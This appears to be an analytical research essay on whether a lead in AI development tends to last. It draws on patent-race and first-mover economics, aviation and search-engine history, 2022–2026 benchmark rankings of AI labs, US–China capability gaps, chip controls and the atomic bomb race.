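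In the model, an AI that gets each step right with probability g and can retry a failed step up to ℓ times completes all n steps with probability [1 − (1 − g)^(1+ℓ)]^n, provided it can keep track of a task that long. Suppose the leader's AI gets 99 percent of steps right and the follower's gets 95 percent. On a 50-step task without retries, the leader succeeds 61 percent of the time and the follower 8 percent. With one retry per step, the figures are 99.5 percent and 88 percent.

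The paper therefore predicts that cheap followers will catch up fastest on long tasks that allow recovery from mistakes, while the best models will keep their advantage on tasks that don't. Retrying helps only when the follower can notice its mistake, which isn't always possible. AI research probably includes both kinds of task. An AI can debug an experiment many times at little cost, but a mistake in a training run that takes months may be very expensive. So a follower could match the leader in most daily work and still fall behind because of a few large decisions.

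### Why a small lead can make a rival give up

A follower that could overtake the leader may still decide not to try. Economists have studied this decision in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery gets most of the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) presents three models with very different results.

In the first, two firms do research at the same fixed pace, and the longer a firm has been at it, the more likely it is to make the discovery at any given moment. The patent is valuable enough to repay one firm's research, but if both kept going until one succeeded, both would expect to lose money. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other gives up immediately.

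If both firms continued, their prospects would improve with experience, and the leader would be the first to expect to break even despite the competition. From then on, nothing the follower did could make the leader quit, so the follower, still expecting a loss, would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything. It stays out because it has no chance of becoming the favourite, even though luck plays a part and it might have had nearly as good a chance of making the discovery as the leader.

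The second model divides the research into two stages. Finishing the first stage depends partly on luck, so the less experienced firm may do it first. That firm is then closer to the patent than its rival, which may have to give up. This chance of overtaking may make it worthwhile for the less experienced firm to compete, depending on the costs.

The third model removes luck but lets each firm see its rival's progress only after a delay. In each period, a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. A follower that is two or more steps behind gives up. A follower that is one step behind might catch up if the leader goes slowly to save money, so each firm has to keep its pace unpredictable.

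Suppose the patent is worth 10, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and each has an equal chance of winning a tie. In equilibrium, the leader takes a single step 60 percent of the time and a double step 40 percent of the time. The follower gives up 60 percent of the time and takes a double step 40 percent of the time. They tie 24 percent of the time and the follower wins half of those ties, so it wins 12 percent of the time overall. As the delay in seeing each other's progress shrinks towards zero, the lead that is enough to make the follower quit also shrinks towards zero.

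The results differ depending on whether the leader can be sure of staying ahead at every stage. It can if progress accumulates steadily and it sees what the follower is doing in time to respond. A small lead no longer guarantees a win if a lucky discovery can put the follower ahead, or if the follower can make progress unseen. AI development is closer to the second case, since companies keep much of their research secret and a new method can change who is ahead.

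The size of the prize also matters. The first model applies only when two firms cannot both expect to profit from competing to the end. If both could, neither would quit, and a project that thinks AGI is worth trillions of dollars may well expect such a profit. In the third model, however, a bigger prize does not tempt a follower two or more steps behind, since that follower cannot win. All three models give most of the reward to the first firm, but a project that expected second place to be valuable would have another reason to keep going.

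### Leaders tied to an old technology

In patent-race models, firms own what they learn. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) instead considers countries in which firms learn from one another, and shows how a country's success with one technology can keep it from adopting the next.

In their model, Britain leads in manufacturing. British firms gain experience and become more productive, so British wages are high. Then a new technology appears that will eventually be better than the old one but is at first less productive for anyone experienced with the old one. Suppose a British worker makes 10 units a day with the old technology and would make 6 with the new, and that American workers earn 43 percent of the British wage. A British firm would lose money by switching. An American firm using the new technology gets 60 percent of Britain's output per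 worker for 43 percent of the wage, so it can undercut the British. American firms then gain experience with the new technology and may overtake Britain.

Each British firm can sensibly wait for the others to go through the new technology's unproductive early years, because it could then use what they learned. Since all the firms reason this way, none of them switches. A government could in principle solve the problem by subsidising the new technology.

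Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for such a reversal. The difference in wages must be large, the new technology must at first look unproductive to experienced producers, experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one, and the new one must eventually be much better. They think this may help explain why England overtook the Netherlands and the United States later overtook England. They also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, shortly before Japan's long stagnation of the 1990s became apparent. Their theory does not predict when a leader will lose its position.

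The third condition is the most doubtful for AI. A company that switched to a new kind of model could still use most of its chips, many of its engineers and much of its data. A large AI company also keeps what it learns from its own experiments, so it has more reason than a small British manufacturer to accept a few bad months. The theory would fit better if a new design needed very different hardware, or if the leader's customers and investors would not tolerate a temporary drop in quality.

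### What happened to business pioneers

For a long time, studies of business seemed to show that going first was an advantage. Companies that called themselves pioneers had market shares of about 30 percent on average, and many led their markets. Lieberman and Montgomery say that to gain this advantage, a pioneer needs technology it can keep to itself, scarce resources it can take before others do, customers who find it hard to switch, or a product that becomes more useful as more people use it.

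*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) contrasts the advantages of being first with the benefits of being late. Later firms can use what the pioneer paid for, wait until it is clear what works, enter when the technology changes, and exploit the pioneer's slowness to adapt.

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) exposed a serious flaw in the studies that favoured pioneers. Those studies relied mostly on databases of surviving companies, so they left out pioneers that had gone out of business. One database also relied on companies to say whether they were "one of the pioneers", and 52 percent said they were. A firm that has dominated a market for decades may sincerely but wrongly believe it was the first to enter.

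Golder and Tellis used accounts written at the time, drawn from 450 articles and 125 books, to study about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found enough information to calculate results for 36 categories. They picked 17 of these because they were fairly recent consumer products, 12 because their leading brands had stayed strong for 60 years, and seven because they had a famous pioneer. The selection of the second and third groups should have favored pioneers in the results.

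| | First firm to sell the product | Market leader during early growth |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still market leader | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered on average 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. For example, Chux was the first disposable diaper, in 1950, and Pampers followed in 1961. Golder and Tellis attribute these firms' success to their willingness to commit large resources to a market once they saw its potential.

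About half of the difference between the old estimate of pioneers' average market share, 30 percent, and the new one, 10 percent, comes from counting pioneers that failed. Those that survived had an average share of 19 percent. The rest of the difference is probably due to the study's stricter test of who was first.

The table does not show that followers usually beat pioneers, because its second column leaves out firms that entered late and failed. Golder and Tellis picked the early leaders because they were already leading when the market took off. A company deciding when to enter cannot choose to be an early leader. The study corrected the survivor bias in the evidence about pioneers, but it did not measure the failure rate of followers.

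Which company counts as the pioneer also depends on what counts as a new product. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant to copying machines, behind 3M's Thermofax, while Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer of copying onto plain paper. Golder and Tellis had already argued that if we define markets narrowly enough, every leader becomes a pioneer. Competing definitions of AGI create the same difficulty.

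Market share also differs from profit, since a pioneer might earn well for several years and then sell the business. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study by William Boulding and Markus Christen in which pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. If those early profits could buy lasting power, the later decline would matter little to the argument about AGI.

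Pioneers do especially badly where technology changes quickly and customers agree about what is better. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which also covers 36 product categories, found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in categories where later technology was much better. They did better where customers cared about variety. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a study of European mobile phone companies, which found that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. AI models improve quickly, and most customers prefer a more capable model at the same price, so if AI competition works like ordinary business, we should expect the leader to change often.

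### The Comet and the Boeing 707

The British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in commercial service in May 1952. The Boeing 707 followed in October 1958. Boeing and its customers then took most of the market. Boeing built 1,010 aircraft of the 707 family, while de Havilland built 114 Comets, including prototypes.

The Comet had a fatal weakness its makers did not understand. In January 1954, one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, grounded its other Comets, and This Day in Aviation reports that de Havilland's engineers recommended more than 60 modifications. Flights resumed in March, but in April another Comet broke up near Naples, and the model left passenger service for more than four years.

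Investigators put a Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights. They concluded that metal fatigue could make the fuselage fail after about 1,000 cycles. The aircraft lost near Elba had been through 1,290. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* describes the Comet's design philosophy as "safe-life", in which engineers assign critical parts a safe number of flights or hours, and which gives little protection if that number is wrong.

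De Havilland eventually fixed the problem. The redesigned Comet 4 began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before the 707, but still lost to it. MiGFlug's *The de Havilland Comet* describes the 707 as bigger, faster and more economical. De Havilland could strengthen the Comet's fuselage, but it would have needed a new aircraft to match the 707's size.

MiGFlug credits the 707's success partly to the years when the Comet was grounded. The grounding did help, because the Comet spent less than two years of its lead of almost six and a half years in regular passenger service. But Boeing had started its own jet before the accidents of 1954, and it spent $16 million on a prototype without a committed customer. The prototype flew in July 1954 and also led to a military tanker, which gave Boeing a second market for the same work. Boeing's better product and larger size might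 therefore have beaten the Comet even without the accidents, but we can't tell from one case how much each of these factors mattered.

For AI, the Comet illustrates the leader's problems more than a follower's cunning. The leader was the first to use a new technology under real conditions, so it discovered the flaws first. Its rivals learned about metal fatigue from the crash investigation without losing aircraft of their own.

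### Web search

Google is among the most successful late entrants. It launched in 1998, about four years after WebCrawler and Lycos, two of the first popular web search engines, and almost three years after AltaVista, which was then one of the best.

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by how well their words matched a search. Google also used the links between pages. Each link to a page counted in its favour, and links from pages that many others linked to counted for more. This design suited a growing web because matching words became less useful as more pages contained the same ones, while the number of links to learn from grew.

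The established companies could have copied the idea, at least in outline, because Google's founders had described it in a 1998 research paper. A patent covered their method but not every use of links. But several search companies were turning themselves into portals, which made money by keeping visitors on pages full of news and advertisements. A search engine that quickly sent people elsewhere did not fit that business very well. In 2000, Yahoo hired Google to provide its search results, which brought Google more users. People could also switch search engines just by typing a different address.

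Google entered web search late but has dominated it for more than two decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that leads always fade. It was among the first to offer a search engine good enough for most people to stay with, and it then had the income, data and brand to defend its position. Similarly, one AGI project could eventually win even if it isn't the first.

### A leader that speeds itself up

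Neither de Havilland nor AltaVista had a product that could improve itself. De Havilland could use the Comet's earnings to pay engineers, but people still had to design the next aircraft, just as people at AltaVista had to find better ways to rank pages. A follower with better engineers was therefore competing against people who worked at roughly the same speed as they had before taking the lead.

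A leading AI project may speed up. If its AI doubles the pace of its research while the follower's weaker AI raises the follower's pace by only 50%, the follower's engineering has to be 1.33 times as good just to stop the gap from growing. The follower's better design may help, since a faster or more capable AI also does better research, but the follower needs that benefit before the leader crosses the threshold.

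In the cases described here, overtaking took years. The 707 entered service more than six years after the Comet, and the successful followers in Golder and Tellis's post-war categories entered about five years after the pioneers. If AI sped up research equally for leader and follower, such a contest might take only months, although the parts that depend on construction or long training runs would take longer. A follower could therefore still overtake the leader during a fast takeoff, but only if its AI were nearly as good as the leader's.

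Self-improvement could also remove some of the leader's usual weaknesses. The leader could have thousands of AI researchers test a rival's method without interrupting its main project, and they might discover the method independently before the rival had finished using it. If the leader can copy a method within a week, a follower that the method makes twice as fast as the leader recovers only one week of its lag.

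## Who has led AI development since 2022

AI laboratories have overtaken one another within months, and sometimes within weeks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each ranked first on some widely used measure since 2022. Which one was ahead at a given time often depends on whether the ranking is based on programmers' opinions, users' votes between anonymous answers, or the combined results of many tests.

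### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek-R1

Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI turned it into a famous product with ChatGPT, released in November 2022. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the release took Google entirely by surprise. OpenAI then led for about three years, mostly without a serious challenger.

A lead could last more than a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

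OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* lists three tests on which DeepSeek reported that R1 scored slightly higher than o1, including AIME (79.8 percent against 79.2). On the broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), R1 scored 139 and o1 scored 143. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so R1's four-point deficit amounted to about three months of progress.

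Google returned to the lead when Gemini 2.5 Pro took the ECI record at the end of March 2025, but OpenAI's o3 took the record back 16 days later.

### Three companies near the top

Second Thoughts describes almost all insiders as agreeing by late 2025 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. Its lead was largest in coding agents, which let a model work through a long software task by itself. Most programmers who used such tools preferred Claude Code.

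The ECI gives a different order. In scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, these public models set the records between November and April:

| Release date | Model | Company | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
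| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

None of these records came from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 in February. But each record beat the previous one by less than two points, and the uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so the true order may have been different. The insiders were also using a different standard, how well a model and the software around it did their own work, and a company can lead in that without having the highest benchmark average.

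The Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis also showed a close race. At the turn of the year, OpenAI led with 50 points, followed by Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*). In February, Google moved four points ahead of Anthropic (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

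By spring, OpenAI had also recovered its standing among programmers. Second Thoughts wrote that most people considered GPT-5.5 about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and that many insiders were going back to OpenAI's tools for coding and research. It said the contest between the two companies was too close to call.

The same analysis judged that Google could not keep pace. In an informal survey, fewer than one percent of respondents preferred Gemini for coding, though the audience may have favoured Anthropic. Some Google DeepMind engineers had reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Claude. Second Thoughts still cautioned against ruling Google out, given its income, chips, data and staff. In July, a blogger fitted trends to the Artificial Analysis scores and found Google already behind the Chinese laboratories and improving slowly.

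On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on that index, although only selected users had access to it. Its successor, Gemini 4 Neon, followed on November 18 and was slightly better and about 17 percent cheaper per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Yet Neon ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google's return shows how little we can infer from a few bad quarters about a company with that much money and talent. Second Thoughts may still have been right about programmers' preferences, since a company can score high on an index without having a popular coding tool.

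### Why Meta and xAI fell short

Training a leading model costs billions of dollars. In spring 2026, Second Thoughts counted only five companies that had been able to spend that much: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.

xAI is the clearest case of compute failing to buy the lead. It built two gigantic data centres in record time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and scored 147 on the ECI, while GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 150. Both compute estimates are speculative, but they would have to be very wrong to make xAI look efficient. By the following spring, key staff were leaving, and xAI had so little use for the first of its data centres that it was handing it over to Anthropic.

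Users rated xAI's answers highly despite this history. In March 2026, its best model came second on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It scored 1,495 points, just ahead of Google's and OpenAI's. xAI did not have a comparable position in coding agents.

According to Second Thoughts, Meta struggled because of dysfunction and constant changes of leadership. Its open model Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April 2025, the same month o3 scored 147, which put Meta about a year behind. Meta had also trained Maverick with less compute than DeepSeek used for V3, so it had not put its wealth into that training run.

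A year later, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155, less than three points below the best public model of the time, or about two months behind at 14 points a year. Second Thoughts was therefore too harsh to see no obvious reason to think Meta would ever produce a cutting-edge general model. Money and compute can apparently bring a badly run project close to the leaders within a year. Getting ahead also seems to require good research decisions and people who stay long enough to carry them out.

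### How to measure a gap

Estimates of how far China is behind in AI, such as "five months", depend on the method used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), applies several methods to Moonshot's model Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026. All the figures use a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3.

The usual way to measure the gap is to find how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. Laboratories release models at intervals, so exact matches are rare. K3's score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, then 5.3 months old, and GPT-5.4 Pro, then 4.4 months old, so the gap is between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

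Another method fits a smooth line to each country's best scores and measures the distance between the lines, which is 6.1 months. This method depends less on the timing of individual releases, but it would miss a sudden improvement, which people suspected K3 might be.

One can also compare scores on a single date. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best public model that July, had about 160 points, 4.5 more than K3. At the usual gain of 14 points a year, that lead equals a little under four months of progress.

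The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. Using the fitted trend, scaling01 expects Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview by March 2027, 11 months after its launch in April 2026. This gap is so much longer because Mythos was far above the American trend and the Chinese line rises more slowly. It is the right measure of how long the leader can use an ability before rivals have it, but it is a forecast.

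The choice of test matters at least as much. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, or 2.9 months by fitted trends. More than half of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, on which K3 was strong. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test that feeds into the ECI, K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

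Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones depends on how it defines catching up. Between January and May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if random resampling of the test results put it ahead at least 5 percent of the time. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the gap was six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

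Old and new scores on the same index may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or removed several tests in June and gave more weight to agents. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka warns that a change in score between versions of the index may reflect the new tests as well as the new models. The ranking of models on a given date is still meaningful, but we cannot use Google's 57 points in February to measure how much Gemini has improved since.

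### What public scores miss

All these methods compare public models, and the leaders don't always release their best one. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and selected partners got it on April 7, though possibly in a different version. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, which is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview.

scaling01 converts Anthropic's own figures into an ECI score of about 161 for Mythos Preview. The best public model in late February had 156.6. If the February version was already as good as the April one, Anthropic was using a model more than four points better than anything outsiders could see, which is worth nearly four months of normal progress. We can't conclude that it was four months ahead of OpenAI and Google, because they had unreleased models as well.

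American companies may hide more in this way than Chinese ones. The blogger scaling01 thinks safety testing alone could add a month to the gap, because American laboratories test more thoroughly before release. In July, scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished their next models and were holding them back because of legal uncertainty. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later, which is consistent with this.

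Benchmarks can also understate how far behind a laboratory is, because the laboratory knows which tests everyone watches and can train towards them. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested for this with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 was about as capable as American models two months older on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which CAISI had fixed before seeing the results.

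| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (public mathematics problems) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software repairs) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (unpublished software tasks) | 78% | 44% |

Part of this contrast arises because the public tests have become too easy, and two scores near 100 percent can't differ by much. Comparing odds (successes per failure) partly corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds were 2.7 times V4's on GPQA-Diamond and 4.4 times on the abstract puzzles, so the gap is still larger on the test that developers could not see in full.

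Public tests have other faults. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, ranging from 2 percent of one mathematics test to 42 percent of another. It also warns that a model's high rank on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

### The gap between the United States and China

Stanford HAI concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". It bases this on Arena, where the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* gives the underlying scores as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

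The percentage lead means very little because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, matter only for the differences between them. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the lead from 2.7 to 1.6 percent without changing any model's chance of winning a vote. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000, so voters would have preferred the American model at least 85 percent of the time. Chinese models have come much closer in the kinds of answers that ordinary users compare.

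Stanford HAI states that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025. This is hard to reconcile with State of AI's finding that no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena's overall ranking, or with Epoch AI's index, on which American models have set every record since 2023.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models, all Chinese, were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. The gap was four months on tasks that test one skill at a time and seven months on long simulated attacks on a company network.

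| Comparison | Date | Test | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | 2023 to December 2025 | ECI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Closed and open | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| US and China | March 2026 | Arena votes | 2.7% | Stanford HAI |
| Closed and open | March 2026 | Arena votes | 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024 | Stanford HAI |
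| US and DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI's set | 8 months | CAISI |
| Closed models and GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| US and Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |

The comparisons by country and by openness overlap heavily, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

The most dramatic claims were about Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of building web pages, and had beaten Opus 4.8 in general text while costing 40 percent less. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was weaker than the best American models at cyberattacks. When tested on 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code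 of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times.

Followers charge less. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on single-skill tasks as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. But Chinese models have not won much of the market, and Second Thoughts reports that Chinese companies often use American ones. Customers who want the best agent may have little use for a cheap model that is eight months behind.

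### Chip controls

Chinese companies have stayed this close with far less compute, partly because they could rent advanced Nvidia chips in other countries. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for large amounts of this overseas computing power. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas access entirely.

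Longer intervals between releases would widen the gap even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. Moonshot's newest model is three months old on average with a release every six months, and would be six months old on average with a release every year. Less compute would probably also make each new model weaker. But Moonshot's estimate is for a complete loss of access, and the licensing system may not be that strict in practice.

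Enforcing the chip controls has long been a problem. Stan reported in *White House* (2026) that a White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 with banned Nvidia chips and with answers from American models, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official is right, K3 is evidence that the controls leaked, and it doesn't show that China no longer needs American chips. Reuters noted in November that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, could also undercut the controls.

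A country's supply of chips limits both how good its AI models are and how much it can use them. Second Thoughts argues that China doesn't have nearly enough data centres to run agents as intensively as Americans are starting to. Even if two countries had equally good models, one could get much more work out of them.

In the long term, the controls might help China. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the controls restrict access to chips in the short term but give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development. Huang has made a similar argument against the controls. Second Thoughts replies that China was already racing to replace foreign chips, would do so with or without controls, and will need many years to catch up. If that is right, the controls lengthen the American lead during those years.

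### Short leads, few leaders

This record could be read as evidence that first place does not matter much. Google led the Artificial Analysis index in February, seemed to have fallen behind in May, led again in October and was third in November. No company has turned a lead on a general index into an advantage that its main rivals could not overcome.

The other reading is that there are few serious contenders and that the process expected to make a lead grow has barely started. Second Thoughts argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have benefited from an ordinary business loop in which success attracts investors, customers and talented staff. AI was not good enough to speed up research dramatically until 2026, so most of the record provides little evidence about recursive self-improvement. Engineers at the leading companies can now use models that nobody else has. Second Thoughts predicts that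 at least one of the two will stay in front for the next few years.

The same companies have stayed at the top, though their order changes constantly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the first three places on the Artificial Analysis index at the turn of 2026, and the same three held them in November. Google's recovery counts against the idea that the field had narrowed to two. No new company has joined the top three, and the most likely candidates, Meta and xAI, already had billions to spend.

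If self-improvement were already making leads last, we would expect companies to hold first place for longer in late 2026 than before. Gemini 4 Carbon held it for three weeks or less, which suggests that this is not happening yet. The evidence is weak because it covers a short time and only the models that companies chose to show.

Short leads in the past don't guarantee that a future lead will be harmless. If the leading American company is two months ahead of the next and capability starts to double every month, the leader will be 4 times as capable as its nearest rival and 256 times as capable as a Chinese company eight months behind. The same growth could therefore leave several American companies in contention and Chinese ones far behind, unless the Chinese companies could copy or buy what the Americans had.

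## What races between states show

No AI company has yet had a lead large enough to show how it would use one. The United States had such a lead from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. People cite this case both for and against the view that being first to AGI would be decisive. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a military advantage that perhaps only nuclear weapons can match. Sceptics point out that the United States did not use its monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union, and that the monopoly lasted only four years.

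### Racing a German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following spring the German war office had a secret project to study it. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In 1940, two of them, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, told the British government that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. They thought the threat of retaliation in kind would be the best defence against a German bomb, so they urged Britain to start work even if it never intended to attack with one.

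The American effort to build an atomic bomb began slowly. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) describes three years of work under a badly run committee, whose head filed away a British report on how to build a bomb without showing it to the scientists. The government made a major commitment only in September 1942. Over the next three years it spent more than 100 times as much as in the previous three.

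At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people and took 0.4 percent of America's GDP. Scientific work accounted for only about 8 percent of the programme's $1.83 billion cost. Most of the rest went on huge plants at Oak Ridge, which separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and at Hanford, which made plutonium, another bomb fuel. The United States pursued both routes at once because nobody knew which would work in time. It tested a plutonium bomb on July 16, 1945, and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month.

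America's crash programme to build an atomic bomb started about three months after Germany had decided against building one. The historian Mark Walker writes that German Army Ordnance decided that nuclear research could not influence the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, the physicist Werner Heisenberg expressed scepticism at a decisive meeting with the military in June 1942. The Nuclear Museum quotes the armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalling that production would have taken at least two years to prepare even with maximum support. The government continued research on reactors but did not order a bomb.

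Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Walker considers the two countries' work comparable until the summer of 1942. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that the Germans never understood how a bomb would work and that nobody asked them to find out. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on its wartime nuclear research, a two-hundredth of what it spent on the V-2 rocket. But Popp and colleagues also think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined programme by about mid-1940. The Allies had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1940, but they had no close rival by the time they were spending most of the money on their own.

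They didn't know this, partly because they spied surprisingly little on the German programme. In late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb to deter and left the Manhattan Project. Haydn Belfield (2022) says in *Are you really in a race?* that no other scientist did the same. Belfield thinks the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew, but that their mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. In peacetime, the government would have found it much harder to justify the cost. Ord also thinks the decision to race was reasonable, since otherwise Hitler might have been the only one with a bomb.

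### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Its spies had collected perhaps 10,000 pages about the American and British work. In 1943 they reported that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides to set off a nuclear explosion.

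Ord cites the usual estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Without it, the American monopoly would probably have lasted five or six years instead of four. Even with Fuchs's description, the Soviet Union still had to do the industrial work, and it needed almost four more years to build a bomb. Uranium captured in Germany saved it about a year in starting its first plutonium reactor.

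The United States gave away some information itself. Days after Nagasaki, it published an official history of the bomb project that left out the most sensitive details. The first version mentioned that a reactor can "poison" itself by producing a substance that stops the chain reaction. Officials removed the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and noticed the deletion. The most valuable secret, that a bomb was possible, was already public after Hiroshima. The Soviet government expanded its programme immediately, much as AI laboratories built reasoning models after OpenAI announced o1.

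From this history, Ord estimates that even a laboratory as well protected as Los Alamos would lose its key AI ideas to rivals within two months to two years. He admits this may be too pessimistic, because the Soviet Union could recruit from an unusually large network of communist sympathisers. But a thief who stole an AI model's weights would need chips to run it but no equivalent of Hanford, so theft could help an AI project much sooner than it helped the Soviet bomb project.

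### Four years of monopoly

For most of those four years, the United States had very few bombs. The US Department of Energy (1993) declassified the official totals after the Cold War. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

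A month after Hiroshima, the US Army Air Forces estimated that they needed at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. In both series of stockpile figures, the total passed 123 only in 1949, the year the US nuclear monopoly ended. The bombs were also heavy, awkward to carry and slow to assemble. In the spring of 1947, the United States probably had parts for seven, none of them assembled.

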